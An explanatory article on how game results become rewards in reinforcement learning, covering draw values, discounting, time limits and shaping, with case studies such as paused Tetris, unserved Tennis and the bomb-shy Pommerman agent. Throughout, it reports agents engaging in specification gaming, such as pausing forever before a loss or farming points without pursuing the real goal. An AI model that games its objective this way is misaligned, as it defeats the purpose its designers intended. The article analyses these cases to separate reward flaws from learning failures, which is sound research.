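# Draws, resignations and partial credit in game-playing AI: what they show about specifying objectives

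## How a game's result becomes a reward

Reinforcement learning trains computer programs by trial and error. The program, or agent, observes the state of an environment, chooses an action and receives a number called the reward. Training adjusts the agent's behaviour to maximise the total reward. Games have long been the field's main testing ground, from backgammon in the 1990s through Atari video games to Go, poker and StarCraft. In *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of anecdotes about surprising behaviour in machine learning, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) attribute this largely to convenience, because games take little computation to simulate, often run faster than real time, and come with scoring systems that their designers have refined over years.

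The rules of chess determine who won, whereas anyone who trains a robot to tidy a kitchen has to decide what counts as tidy. But a game-playing agent learns from numbers, and somebody still has to choose them. The rules of most games only rank a win above a draw and a draw above a loss. The designer has to decide how much a draw is worth, when the game is over, what happens if time runs out first, and whether progress earns anything by itself. *Self-Play Learning Without a Reward Metric* (2019) separates a game's result (win, draw or loss) from its fuller outcome, which includes the length of the game and the margin of victory, and the designer also has to decide how much of that outcome to reward. These decisions make up the specification, which covers the reward, the rules for ending a game, the time limit, the scoring and the tiebreaks.

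An episode is one play of the game, from the start until the environment ends it. In the simplest scheme for chess, every reward in the episode is zero except the last, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. These rewards make the game zero-sum, since one side's gain always equals the other's loss. The agent often trains by self-play, against copies of itself, so its opponents improve as it does. In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) used self-play to teach simulated bodies to wrestle and take penalty kicks. Their wrestlers did worst when they trained only against the newest copy, and better when they also faced older ones.

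### What a draw is worth

Let W, D and L stand for the rewards for a win, a draw and a loss. The draw value d puts the draw on a scale where a loss is 0 and a win is 1:

d = (D − L) / (W − L)

Doubling all three rewards, or adding ten to each, does not change d. The schemes +1, 0, −1 and 1, ½, 0 both give d = ½, so an agent should play identically under either, as long as the timing of the reward makes no difference.

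The draw value determines how much risk a player should accept. Suppose a game is heading for a draw, and the player can either let it go that way or try something that wins with probability p, loses with probability q and otherwise still ends in a draw. Settling for the draw is worth d. The attempt is worth p + (1 − p − q)d. It is the better choice when

p + (1 − p − q)d > d

which simplifies to p(1 − d) > qd. In words, the player should take the risk only if P(win)/P(loss) exceeds d/(1 − d).

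A gamble that wins 20% of the time, loses 30% and draws the rest has a win-to-loss ratio of two-thirds. Under chess scoring the threshold is 1, so a player should decline the gamble and take a draw, because the gamble averages 0.45 points and the draw gives 0.5. Football leagues give three points for a win and one for a draw (they used to give two for a win, and changed it to discourage draws). That makes d = ⅓ and the threshold ½, so the same gamble is now correct, averaging 1.1 points against 1 for the draw.

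Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) valued a draw lower in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, which used a two-player version of the computer game Snake. A player wins by eating all the apples of its own colour first or by cutting off the other snake, and a head-on collision is a tie. To make one of their agents reckless, they gave it +100 for a win, −50 for a tie and −100 for a loss, plus 10 for each apple. Ignoring the apples, d = ¼, so a tie is worth the same as a gamble with one chance of winning for every three of losing.

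Some reward schemes score a draw as low as a loss. In Bansal and colleagues' sumo task, the winner gets +1000, the loser gets −1000, and both wrestlers get −1000 for a draw. Any gamble with some chance of winning is therefore better than a draw. *CompetEvo* (2024), which uses a sumo task with the same penalty, explains that the penalty encourages confrontation and that the agents might not learn aggressive behaviour without it.

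| Scheme | Win | Draw | Loss | d | P(win)/P(loss) must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1 | ½ | 0 | ½ | 1 |
| Football | 3 | 1 | 0 | ⅓ | ½ |
| Reckless Snake agent, Könighofer and colleagues | +100 | −50 | −100 | ¼ | ⅓ |
| Sumo, Bansal and colleagues | +1000 | −1000 | −1000 | 0 | 0 |

A zero-sum game that treats both players alike must have d = ½. Any other value gives the two sides a common interest, which in these schemes is to avoid draws. In sumo, for example, the two players' rewards add up to −2000 after a draw and 0 after a decisive bout. Draws can also be discouraged without changing their reward. *GameSmith* (2026), which describes self-play on a large set of synthesised games, keeps the draw at 0 for both sides. Two improving players could then end up drawing every game, as they do in noughts and crosses, which would leave the agent with a constant reward of 0 and nothing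 to learn from. To prevent this, the paper includes a game only if at least a quarter of the episodes between two simple reference programs end decisively. Draw rates in training then stayed between 3% and 15%.

The draw value covers only the result, and the rest of the reward can swamp it. Könighofer and colleagues also trained a cautious snake, whose ties cost 100 points, exactly as its losses did. On the risk rule alone, with d = 0, it should have gambled on anything. It kept away from the other snake and collected apples, because each apple paid 30, a win by apples paid 100, and a win by cutting off the opponent paid nothing. (The cautious and the reckless snake trained on different maps, so the contrast between them is suggestive at best.)

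### What time is worth

Most reinforcement learning also discounts future rewards, multiplying a reward k steps away by γ^k, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a win worth 1 now is worth 0.61 if it comes 50 steps later, and a loss of −1 shrinks to −0.61. An agent that is going to win therefore does better by finishing quickly, while one that is going to lose does better by dragging the game out, even if the extra moves don't affect the result.

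When the discount factor γ is 1, a reward is worth the same however late it arrives. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the example of a navigation task with a reward of +1 on arrival, where an agent has no incentive to arrive sooner without discounting. Similarly, a player in a winning position gets the same reward for winning now or in two hundred moves. The delay does no harm unless a move limit or a repetition rule turns the won game into a draw.

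A designer can also subtract a small amount of reward at every step. Much like discounting, this encourages a winning agent to finish quickly, but it reverses the incentive for a losing agent, which now does best to lose at once. If a loss gives a reward of −1 and each step gives −0.01, losing immediately totals −1, while losing after 50 steps totals −1.5.

Discounting also means that the +1, 0, −1 and 1, ½, 0 scales are no longer equivalent. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.99 can choose between an immediate draw and a certain win 100 steps later. On the 1, ½, 0 scale, the draw is worth 0.5 and the win 0.37, so the agent should take the draw. On the +1, 0, −1 scale, the draw is worth 0 and the win is still worth 0.37, so the agent should play for the win. So d describes a scheme completely only if there is no discounting or all results arrive at the same time.

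The sumo wrestlers, for example, were trained with a discount factor of 0.995. If a bout is 100 steps from a decisive clash and 500 steps from its time limit, a win is worth 606 after discounting and a loss −606. A draw comes only when time runs out, by which point the penalty of 1000 has shrunk to 82. The formula then gives an effective draw value of 0.43, not far from that in chess, even though the scheme nominally penalises a draw and a loss equally. The simplest Snake agent of Könighofer and colleagues had a much lower discount factor of 0.5, so a 50-point win ten steps away counts for about 0.05, compared with 10 for an apple within reach. The result therefore counts for almost nothing in that agent's decisions until the game is nearly over.

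Time limits change the objective too. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues argue that if a task ends at a fixed time, the limit is part of the environment and the agent needs to know how much time is left. In their smallest example, the agent can wait for no reward or jump for a reward of 1, but jumping traps it in a second state where it gets a reward of −1 on every later step. The best plan is to wait until the last step and then jump, but an agent that doesn't know how much time is left can do no better than never jumping.

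In another of their tasks, a driver stuck in a queue of cars can stay in line, which moves it forward half the time, or overtake, which works 80% of the time but carries a 10% chance of a crash that ends the episode. The only reward is for reaching the exit, so running out of time is worth the same as crashing, the equivalent of d = 0. An agent that was given the time left learned to adjust its mix of safe and dangerous moves accordingly.

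Even the way the software reports the end of an episode affects what the agent learns. *Gymnasium* (2024) describes a widely used programming interface for such environments, with separate signals for termination, when the game is over and no more reward is available, and truncation, when the experimenter stops the episode before the game is over. If a race terminates after the last lap, the agent should plan for exactly that number of laps. If the race is truncated there instead, the training algorithm adds an estimate of the agent's future reward, so the agent learns to drive as though the race continued.

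### Credit for progress

An agent rewarded only at the end of a game may never receive a reward, because random play may never win. The usual solution is reward shaping, which adds intermediate rewards for progress. Bansal and colleagues rewarded their wrestling agents at every step for staying upright near the centre of the ring, and reduced this reward to zero over roughly the first tenth of training. Dharna and colleagues describe a 2021 competition on NetHack, a dungeon game whose real goal, escaping with an amulet, is reached so rarely that rewarding it alone teaches an agent nothing. Entrants commonly trained on the game's score, and many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels killing monsters. A racing boat that circled forever to collect points is the best-known example of an agent scoring well without pursuing the real goal.

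One form of shaping avoids the danger in principle. It assigns each position s a number φ(s), called its potential, and adds γφ(s′) − φ(s) to the agent's reward whenever the agent moves from s to s′. Over an episode these additions telescope. If the final position has potential zero, everything cancels except a term for the starting position, which the agent cannot influence, so it gains nothing by going round in circles. As *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) recounts, Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 that shaping of this form leaves the best behaviour unchanged and only helps the agent find it faster.

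How much shaping helps depends on how long training runs. In a controlled comparison on an online strategy game, *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that agents with shaping led agents rewarded only for wins and losses by 150 Elo points (the rating scale used in chess) after 24 hours, and by 90 after 48. The final agent trained for far longer on wins and losses alone and reached superhuman play. The developers of the previous best program, however, had reported that without potential-based shaping, their self-play settled into an overly aggressive style that opponents could exploit. Their shaped agent beat the unshaped one in 71.9% of games. Potential-based shaping cannot change which behaviour is best, so the win/loss reward presumably never favoured the aggression, and their training had not run long enough to get past it.

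### Would a perfect maximiser do this?

That aggressive style is an example of a learning failure, which is behaviour that earns less than the stated reward allows because training never found anything better. Specification gaming, which many researchers call reward hacking, is behaviour that satisfies the stated objective while defeating its purpose. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues define it similarly in *Specification gaming* (2020), and they count the training environment and any auxiliary rewards as part of the specification. The distinction matters in practice because better training fixes a learning failure but tends to make specification gaming worse.

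Watching an agent is often not enough to tell whether the stated reward favours its behaviour or the agent failed to learn. The test is whether a perfect maximiser of that reward would behave the same way. If it would get more reward by doing something else, the agent failed to learn.

Jueng (2026), in *Q-Learning Lab*, carries out the test on a classroom exercise small enough to solve exactly. An agent on a five-by-five grid starts in one corner and earns 10 for reaching the opposite corner, eight steps away. Each step before that carries a penalty of 0.1, and the discount factor is 0.95. The grid also contains pits that end the episode, the nearest four steps from the start. Jueng changed the reward for falling into a pit from −10 to +5, and in all ten training runs the agent ended up in a pit. The route to the goal was still better, worth 6.38 from the start after discounting and step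 penalties, compared with about 4.0 for the route to the pit. The agent kept falling into the nearby pit, which ended the episode before it could discover the goal. Jueng admits to having first misread this as reward hacking. When Jueng raised the pit reward to 20, the route to the pit became worth 16.86, and the agent again went there in all ten runs, which was now the better choice.

Jumping into the pit becomes the better choice once the pit reward exceeds 7.77. Without discounting, the threshold would be 9.6, so at a pit reward of 8 or 9, jumping is a mistake only if rewards are not discounted.

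Nobody can compute perfect play in Go, and for most games we need weaker evidence to tell whether unwanted behaviour comes from the reward or from a failure to learn. If some other behaviour would earn more reward, the agent has failed to learn. Comparing what the unwanted and intended behaviours earn shows which one the reward favours. Bansal and colleagues gave some of their wrestlers a step-by-step reward throughout training, and these learned to stand and move towards the centre of the ring. The humanoid ones received 5 per step for staying upright. If a bout lasts at most 500 steps, standing still throughout earns about 840 after discounting, including the draw penalty, whereas an even fight that ends at step 100 earns about 390. On those figures, a perfect maximiser facing an equally passive opponent would also stand still, so the fault lay in the reward.

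The NetHack agents are harder to classify. Dharna and colleagues treat their behavior as reward hacking, and the score did give points for killing monsters. But it also gave points for going deeper into the dungeon. A perfect player might have scored more by descending, in which case the agents stayed on the early levels partly because they could not do any better.

Two complications are common in games. First, the best behaviour in a two-player game depends on the opponent. Drawing every game may be the best possible result against a perfect opponent but a poor one against a weak opponent. Second, sometimes several behaviours earn the maximum reward, so a perfect maximiser might or might not behave as the agent did. For example, an undiscounted agent with a won game earns the same reward whether it finishes or stalls, as long as it eventually wins. Which habit it learns is therefore an accident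 of training.

An agent can also do well throughout training and go wrong only when its surroundings change. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with one that took the wrong order, the agent still followed it and collected penalties. A perfect maximiser would have stopped following, so by this test the case is a learning failure.

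All of this assumes that the people judging the agent have in mind the same rules that the environment applies. Sometimes they do not, and behaviour that looks absurd under the rules they assume may be sensible under the real ones. There is no sharp line between such cases and specification gaming. Krakovna and colleagues mention a simulated robot that was supposed to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, which was possible because of a detail of the simulated physics that its designer had not anticipated. They class this as specification gaming, which is reasonable because nobody wanted the robot to slide.

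The one-legged hopping robot of Pardo and colleagues is a purer case of mistaken rules. It earned reward for distance over a fixed 300 steps, and when it could observe the time remaining, it learned to throw itself forward at the end and fall. That is good technique for covering distance in 300 steps, and a failure only if the task was to keep hopping. To train the robot to keep hopping, the researchers changed how training treated the cut-off, so that running out of time no longer counted as the end of the task. The robot then learned, from episodes of only 200 steps, to hop for at least a million.

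## Refusing to play on: paused Tetris and unserved Tennis

A player who is going to lose has a reason to delay the end of the game, and some games let a player do so for ever. Most console games can be paused, and in tennis nothing happens until somebody serves. Programs have ended up stalling in both ways. In Tetris the program's objective favoured pausing, whereas in Tennis the failure to serve came mostly from training.

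### An objective inferred from a recording

Murphy (2013), in *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings*, tried to automate games for the Nintendo Entertainment System (NES), a 1980s console, including Tetris, without telling the software anything about each game. One program infers an objective from a recording of a person playing, so nobody has to write one down, and a second program searches for button presses that do well by that objective. The paper appeared on 1 April at a humorous computer science conference, but the programs are real.

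The NES keeps the state of a game in 2,048 bytes of memory, including the score, the level and the player's position. Murphy assumed that winning always means some of these values go up. A single value is often not enough to measure progress. In Super Mario Bros., the level number drops from 4 to 1 when the player moves from World 1-4 to World 2-1. The program therefore compares memory locations in order, the way words are alphabetized letter by letter. The world number comes first, and the level number matters only when the worlds are equal.

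To build such an ordering, the program starts with an empty list and adds randomly chosen memory locations, one at a time, until none qualifies. A location qualifies if it rises at least once and never falls between consecutive snapshots in which all the earlier locations on the list stay equal. Even good play sometimes lowers a value (Mario has to step back to get round an obstacle), so the program builds many orderings, some from the whole recording, some from a tenth of it, and some from widely spaced snapshots. It then weights each ordering by how far it climbed between the start and the end of the recording.

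The second program plays the game in an emulator, which can save a position and return to it. Trying every combination of the eight buttons at 60 frames per second would be hopeless, so it works with ten-frame fragments of what the human player pressed. It keeps 40 candidate futures, each a sequence of button presses lasting between 50 and 800 frames, or roughly 1 to 13 seconds. Each round goes as follows:

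1. Take the first ten frames of each future as a candidate for the next move.
2. Play out each candidate in the emulator, followed by each of the futures in turn.
3. Compare the memory at the end with the memory now, and give the candidate credit for the futures in which the orderings rise.
4. Commit to the candidate with the most credit, replace the worst futures with random ones or variations on the best, and start again.

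The program uses search rather than reinforcement learning, but the weighted orderings serve the same purpose as a reward. It worked well on Super Mario Bros., where it found a bug that lets Mario stomp on an enemy above him.

### Why it stacked badly and then paused

In Tetris, the program completed no lines, and Murphy calls its placement of pieces worse than random. This is probably because the game gives a few points for every piece that lands, so dropping pieces as fast as possible looks like steady progress. Completing a line is worth more but takes longer. The board is ten cells wide and each piece fills four, so even the first line needs at least three well-placed pieces, and the program had to find the right button presses by chance among 40 largely random futures.

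As the screen filled up, some of the program's futures began to reach the end of the game, and its placement of pieces improved slightly. Just before the piece that would have ended the game, the program pressed the pause button and never pressed it again. It could do this because Murphy had used that button to get through the menus, which put it among the recorded fragments.

The objective penalized losing only through its effect on the values in memory. In Super Mario Bros., the program once cleared a difficult level and then jumped straight into the first pit of the next one. Murphy's explanation is that dying sent Mario back only one screen, and the objective did not include the number of lives. But in Tetris, losing stops the flow of points and presumably resets many of the values that had been rising.

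Pausing also stops the flow of points, so something else must have made the program prefer it. The program also paused when it was in trouble in Bubble Bobble, and Murphy says this was probably because some values, such as the console's position in the background music, keep rising while the game is paused. The same explanation fits Tetris, since the orderings learned from that game's recording seem to include frame counters. If those counters kept rising during the pause, pausing would have scored slightly more than losing.

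In Bubble Bobble the pause was useful. The program paused for about a thousand frames, discarding bad futures and drawing new ones until it found a good one. It then resumed play and killed three monsters in quick succession. In Tetris the stack had already reached the top, and no sequence of button presses could prevent a loss.

### Would a deeper search have removed the pause?

Readers debated this question in *NES-game playing AI*, a 2013 discussion on the forum LessWrong. One commenter said the program stacked pieces badly because it did not search far enough ahead, or try enough possibilities, to find that lines are worth more than loose pieces. Another replied that the program would still have paused even if it had searched deeply enough to make lines.

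The reply is right about any position that is already lost. If every continuation ends the game within seconds, pausing still scores best however far ahead the program looks. A deeper search would have delayed reaching such a position, perhaps for a very long time. With unlimited foresight, the program would have collected points for as long as it could and then paused one piece before the end. If specification gaming is judged by what a perfect maximiser would do, the pause qualifies, although here a program had inferred the specification from a recording.

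The bad stacking is closer to a learning failure, except that the program was searching rather than learning. But searching deeper might have helped less than the first commenter supposed. Wherever Murphy spells out the scoring, the program adds up the weights of the orderings that rose and ignores how far they rose. Clearing a line for many points could therefore count for no more than placing a piece for a few. Clearing lines would still have been somewhat useful, because it keeps the game going and may raise other values, such as a count of lines.

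Removing the pause button from the list of fragments would have stopped the behaviour without changing what the objective favoured. Murphy was reluctant to do this, and proposed letting the search skip a turn instead, so that it could look for better futures without pausing. That would help in Bubble Bobble but not in a lost game of Tetris. Using the ordinary Tetris score as the objective would have removed the incentive to pause, because a player keeps its points when the game ends and so finishes with the same score whether it pauses for ever or lets the last piece fall.

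### Tennis without a serve

*The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) introduced the software that turned Atari 2600 games into a standard test for learning agents, with the change in score as the reward. In Tennis, an agent gets +1 for each point it wins and −1 for each point it loses. The Farama Foundation's *Tennis*, the documentation for the single-player game, warns that each point begins only when the agent presses the fire button to serve.

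An agent that wins a fraction p of its points earns p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, per point on average. If it wins 40% of them, it loses an average of 0.2 per point. If it never serves, it gets 0, which is better for any agent that expects to lose more than half its points. The shortest possible match is six games of four points each, so a player who loses every point scores −24 and one who wins every point scores +24. Since 0 is halfway between these scores, never serving amounts to a draw that the agent can take at any time, with a draw value of ½.

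Every agent fits this description at the start of training. Bellemare and colleagues found that a player pressing random buttons scored −24.0, while one that did nothing scored 0.0. Their five learning agents, which used the same algorithm with different encodings of the screen or memory, scored between −0.1 and −0.2.

Bellemare and colleagues say that the do-nothing baseline did best in Tennis by essentially refusing to play. They also mention in a footnote that an agent "could choose to play indefinitely by refusing to serve", which is why the software can cut an episode short. They do not quite say that the learning agents stopped serving, only that winning a point takes elaborate behaviour, while simple behaviour is enough to avoid losing points.

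A score near zero does not by itself show that a player never pressed the fire button. Another of their baselines repeated one action 95% of the time and chose at random otherwise, and its best version scored −0.3. Half of the 18 possible actions include the fire button, so this player would have pressed it dozens of times in a five-minute episode.

Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) state more directly, in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, that the agent effectively learns to do nothing in Tennis, for example by not serving. They blame random exploration, which brings far more negative reward than positive. An agent that tries serving loses the point, lowers its estimate of what serving is worth, and serves less often. It then gets less practice at rallies, which is the only way it could learn to win them. Jueng's pit-jumping agent got stuck in much the same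 way.

The reward did allow much better play. One of Bellemare and colleagues' search programs looked up to 300 frames, or five seconds, ahead in the emulator and scored +2.8. A cruder search that saw only about a third of a second ahead scored −23.8, presumably because it could not tell that it was about to lose the point. Here, unlike in the lost game of Tetris, looking further ahead did help, because there were points to be won. Learning agents later caught up. The leaderboard *Atari Games on Atari 2600 Tennis* lists a score of 23.1 for C51, a 2017 agent that predicts a whole distribution of future rewards instead of an average, and 23.9 for Ape-X in 2018. Not serving is therefore a learning failure. (These scores also mean that Toromanoff and colleagues' remark cannot hold for every agent of the time.)

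Refusing to play is a fairly sensible failure, though. In Double Dunk, a basketball game, doing nothing also scored 0.0, but Bellemare and colleagues' learning agents did not learn to do this and scored between −13.1 and −23.2.

Toromanoff and colleagues recommend ending an episode after five minutes without reward instead of limiting its total length. This frees an agent from a stuck game and lets good players reach scores comparable with human records. It does not make serving more attractive, since an agent that holds the ball for five minutes still scores 0.

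### A clock for the server

Stalling is harder to ignore when both players are learning, because one can keep the other from playing. It is also harder to train away in self-play. Two equal players each win half the points, so playing a point is worth 0 on average to each, the same as not playing. In *Multiplayer Support for the Arcade Learning Environment*, Black, Terry and Santos (2020) describe changing the reward in four games where one player could stall indefinitely (Tennis, Double Dunk, Othello and Video Checkers) so that a player who stalls for several hundred frames loses the game.

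The documentation for the Farama Foundation's two-player version of *Tennis* describes a milder rule. A player who has not served within three seconds of receiving the ball gets −1, and the timer starts again. A player who holds the ball for 72 seconds therefore loses as much reward as one who loses every point of the shortest possible match, and still has to play the match. The documentation says this is "no longer a purely zero-sum game", because the opponent gets nothing when the timer runs out. Black and colleagues still list Tennis among their zero-sum games, which would be correct if their version gave the opponent a matching reward.

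If the server wins 30% of points, serving is worth 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 to the server and +0.4 to the receiver. The table compares this with holding the ball for three seconds under the original rule, the serve clock, and a possible alternative that awards the point to the receiver.

| Rule | Serve: server, receiver | Hold: server, receiver | Sum if the server holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clock | −0.4, +0.4 | 0, 0 | 0 |
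| Serve clock | −0.4, +0.4 | −1, 0 | −1 |
| Point to the receiver | −0.4, +0.4 | −1, +1 | 0 |

Without a clock, the server prefers to hold the ball while the receiver wants a serve. The clock makes both prefer a serve, which solves the stalling problem but also gives the players a common interest, much as a penalty for draws does.

This matters for software that assumes a zero-sum game. Many game-playing programs store one value for each position and use its negative as the opponent's value. Such a program would assign the receiver +1 whenever the server's clock ran out, and would therefore rate a stalled serve as better for the receiver than playing the point. The receiver actually gains 0 from the stall and 0.4 from the point.

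The total reward also no longer reliably shows who played better. If one player wins 30 points to the other's 26 but lets the clock run out ten times, that player finishes with 4 − 10 = −6 and the other with −4. Awarding the point to the receiver instead would avoid both problems and still give the server a reason to serve.

Black and colleagues trained agents by self-play under their version of the rule and tested them against a random player. In Tennis, the trained agent moved quickly to the best spot for receiving a basic serve and stayed there. This crude strategy was effective against that opponent.

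### A defensive style that the reward paid for

A player can also serve promptly and then avoid risk for as long as possible. Mohan (2025), in *Learning Tennis Strategy Through Curriculum-Based Dueling Double Deep Q-Networks*, found a pronounced defensive bias of this kind in an agent trained on a simulated tennis match. The agent picks one of a few tactics for each shot, then wins the point, loses it or plays on according to fixed odds adjusted for factors such as fatigue and the opponent's skill. The simulation has no ball or court. The opponent is a skill setting that rose from 0.40 to 0.50 during training and does not adapt to the agent's play.

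The final agent won 98.2% of 500 matches against an opponent of skill 0.50. Across all skill levels tested, it blocked about 94% to 95% of returns, which Mohan compares with roughly 20% to 30% in professional tennis. About 60% to 64% of its rally shots were defensive lobs, compared with 5% to 15% for professionals. However, around nine in ten of its serves were flat and wide, the serve most likely to win the point outright.

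Mohan attributes the caution mainly to a reward function that penalizes lost points more than it rewards won ones. An early version had this imbalance, with a penalty of 5 for losing a point, but the final formula does not. It gives +1 for a point won and −1 for a point lost, with extra reward for winning important points, long rallies or points finished by an aggressive shot. It also reduces the penalty for aggressive errors to 0.8 and adds 0.05 for every shot that keeps the rally going.

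That small reward may explain the lobs. The table shows an agent's expected reward for playing the same rally shot until the point ends. The figures are based on the simulation's basic odds for each shot and ignore fatigue, discounting and the bonuses for important points and long rallies.

| Rally shot | Wins / loses / continues | Points won | Reward per rally | Share of the agent's rally shots |
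|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive lob | 6% / 5% / 89% | 55% | 0.50 | 60–64% |
| Aggressive groundstroke | 16% / 15% / 69% | 52% | 0.45 | 29–32% |
| Neutral shot | 9% / 7% / 84% | 56% | 0.39 | 7–8% |
| Approach to the net | 14% / 13% / 73% | 52% | 0.17 | 0.3–1% |

The neutral shot wins slightly more points than the lob. But a rally of lobs lasts longer and collects about 0.40 in reward for continuing, compared with 0.26 for neutral shots, which more than makes up the difference. The bonus for winning long rallies increases the lob's advantage. The agent's preferences follow reward rather than the share of points won, so an agent that maximised reward perfectly would probably have lobbed too.

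The calculation depends on the description of the simulation, which is inconsistent. Elsewhere Mohan lists small penalties for each step, which would counteract the reward for continuing. Every shot in the table wins more points than it loses, so a high win rate is unsurprising. Yet an earlier, simpler agent that lobbed on 75.5% of its decisions lost 99 of 100 matches. That agent may have faced different odds.

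Earlier versions of the agent came closer to stalling, often looping through defensive shots until the match reached its 750-step limit. Mohan responded by penalising unfinished matches and rewarding attacking play. The final agent's matches against an opponent of skill 0.50 averaged 550 steps. A match that reaches the limit goes to whoever is ahead on sets, then games, then points, so an agent with a lead can still win by keeping the ball in play until the limit.

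## Pommerman: players that stop placing bombs

If a draw had been worth no more than a defeat, the Tennis agents would have gained nothing by refusing to serve. But lowering the value of a draw does not always prevent passive play. One group of researchers in effect lowered it in Pommerman, a research version of the 1983 console game Bomberman, and their agent became so passive that they named it "Cautious".

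### A weapon that kills its owner

*Pommerman* (Resnick, Eldridge and colleagues, 2018) introduced the game as a test for programs that must cooperate and compete at once. Four agents start in the corners of an 11-by-11 board. In the team version, agents in opposite corners play together, and a team wins when both opponents are dead. At each step an agent can move in one of four directions, stay put or place a bomb. It sees only the part of the board around it.

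A bomb explodes ten steps after an agent places it. The flames last two steps and kill any agent they touch, including the bomb's owner. They also destroy wooden walls, which block every route between the agents at the start and often hide useful items. Bombs are the only way to clear a path or kill an agent. If both teams still have a living member after 800 steps, the match is a tie.

Resnick and colleagues warned at the outset that a learning agent may avoid blowing itself up by never placing a bomb. This is a local optimum, meaning that small changes in behaviour make the agent do worse, even though a large change would make it do better. An agent that starts placing bombs before it has learned to escape them does worse than one that places none.

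### What random exploration teaches

*On Hard Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Kartal and colleagues, 2019) calculates how likely an agent is to be killed by its own bomb if it moves at random, as learning agents do at first. The agent has just placed its only bomb and has nine moves before the bomb explodes, with five choices for each move. That makes 5⁹, or about 1.95 million, equally likely sequences. The risk of self-destruction is the share of these sequences that end in a cell the flames reach.

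On a typical starting board, the risk was between 0.38 and 0.46 in the four corners. Even in the safest possible position, the middle of an empty board, it was 0.16. In the worst example, a long corridor with a powerful bomb at one end, only one of the 1.95 million sequences led to safety.

An agent may need to place about eight bombs to reach its opponents. If each bomb has a 0.4 chance of killing the agent, its chance of surviving all eight is 0.6⁸, or about 0.017. Even if the risk per bomb were 0.16, that chance would be only about a quarter. An agent that survives still has no reward at that point, because the game gives rewards only at the end.

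A competent player steps round a corner and runs very little risk, so these figures reflect the agent's lack of skill more than the danger of the game. But the agent's own bombs have mostly killed it, so it places fewer of them and gets less practice at escaping, much like the Tennis agent that stopped serving. *Safer Deep RL with Shallow MCTS* (Kartal, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues, 2019) gives the same estimate of the risk and says that agents commonly learn not to place bombs.

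### The agent named Cautious

In *Accelerating Training in Pommerman with Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Meisheri, Shelke and colleagues skipped the random phase. They recorded 50,000 games played by SimpleAgent, the scripted player supplied with Pommerman, and trained a neural network to copy its moves. They then trained two agents from that network for 100,000 games each, using PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that changes behaviour in small steps.

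The first agent faced easy opponents before hard ones, received extra reward for killing one enemy, and had some of its worst moves overruled. Cautious had none of this help and played alongside an active SimpleAgent. Cautious learned not to place bombs at all, even to break wooden walls, which confined it to its own quarter of the board. It died by accident less often than SimpleAgent but won very few games.

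Cautious trained without the reshaped rewards of Meisheri and colleagues, who say that an agent without them gets −1 for both a tie and a loss. The draw value was therefore 0, as it was for the sumo wrestlers, yet Cautious took no risks.

Discounting may be part of the reason, because it raises the effective draw value, as it did in sumo. Suppose a bomb leads to either a loss in 10 steps or a win in 200, while playing quietly leads to a tie in 700. With a discount factor of 0.99, the loss is worth −0.90, the win 0.13 and the tie almost nothing. The effective draw value is then 0.87, so placing the bomb is better than playing quietly only if it leads to nearly seven wins for every loss. With a discount factor of 0.999, which Kartal and colleagues used in their own Pommerman experiments, the effective draw value is 0.27, and three wins for every eight losses would be enough.

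Giving draws a low value also doesn't help an agent learn how to win. If its bombs never lead to a win and it doesn't discount future rewards, it gets −1 whatever it does.

In 1,000 test games against a team of the first agent, with nothing overruling that agent's moves, Cautious tied 85.5%, won 13.8% and lost 0.7%. Cautious was only partly responsible for the ties, because the first agent had picked up SimpleAgent's habit of moving back and forth between two cells. The first agent also tied 74.7% of its games against the original imitation network, which did place bombs.

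### Was waiting the sensible choice?

Cautious may simply have learned that other players would do the killing. Meisheri and colleagues say that most of its wins came from opponents blowing themselves up or from its teammate's bombs. Their test results depended heavily on the opponents. They ran the first agent with two optional aids. One handed control to SimpleAgent's rules for two or three steps whenever the agent got stuck, and the other blocked moves that would lead straight into an explosion.

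| Version of the opponent | Cautious won | Cautious lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| No aids | 13.8% | 0.7% | 85.5% |
| Freed when stuck | 69.0% | 6.7% | 23.9% |
| Fatal moves blocked | 1.1% | 2.6% | 96.3% |

Cautious won more than two-thirds of its games against opponents that kept moving but had no protection from their own bombs. It won almost none once protection stopped those opponents from killing themselves. The protected opponents won about 31% of the games, although the published figures for that pairing add up to only 86%.

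Other evidence also suggests that avoiding bombs can be good play. RBC Borealis, the laboratory that entered the Skynet team in the 2018 Pommerman competition, describes an agent that learned to beat SimpleAgent without placing any. It waited for SimpleAgent to place a bomb and step towards a free cell, then stepped towards the same cell. The game sends both players back when they try to enter the same cell, so the agent kept SimpleAgent beside its bomb by repeating the move until the bomb exploded. The laboratory calls this policy optimal against SimpleAgent, but it left the agent an easy target for other opponents.

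RBC Borealis also entered a modified SimpleAgent that placed a bomb only when a kill was certain, and it finished seventh of 25. Perez-Liebana, Gaina and colleagues (2019) found a similar advantage for caution in *Analysis of Statistical Forward Planning Methods in Pommerman*, which compared two programs that plan by simulating the game. In free-for-all games against three scripted players, the more careful program won 46.5%, tied 42% and lost 11.5%. The other placed about 30 more bombs per game, killed itself more often, and won 33%, tied 22% and lost 45%. The careful program did better whether a tie counts as a win, a loss or something in between.

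However, Cautious could have earned more reward. Its average reward fell during training and then levelled off, so it ended up worse than the bomb-placing network it started from. With both aids on, Meisheri and colleagues' first agent won 77.8% of its games against teams of SimpleAgents. Those aids only chose among moves that any agent could make, so a win rate of at least 77.8% was possible under the game's rules and reward.

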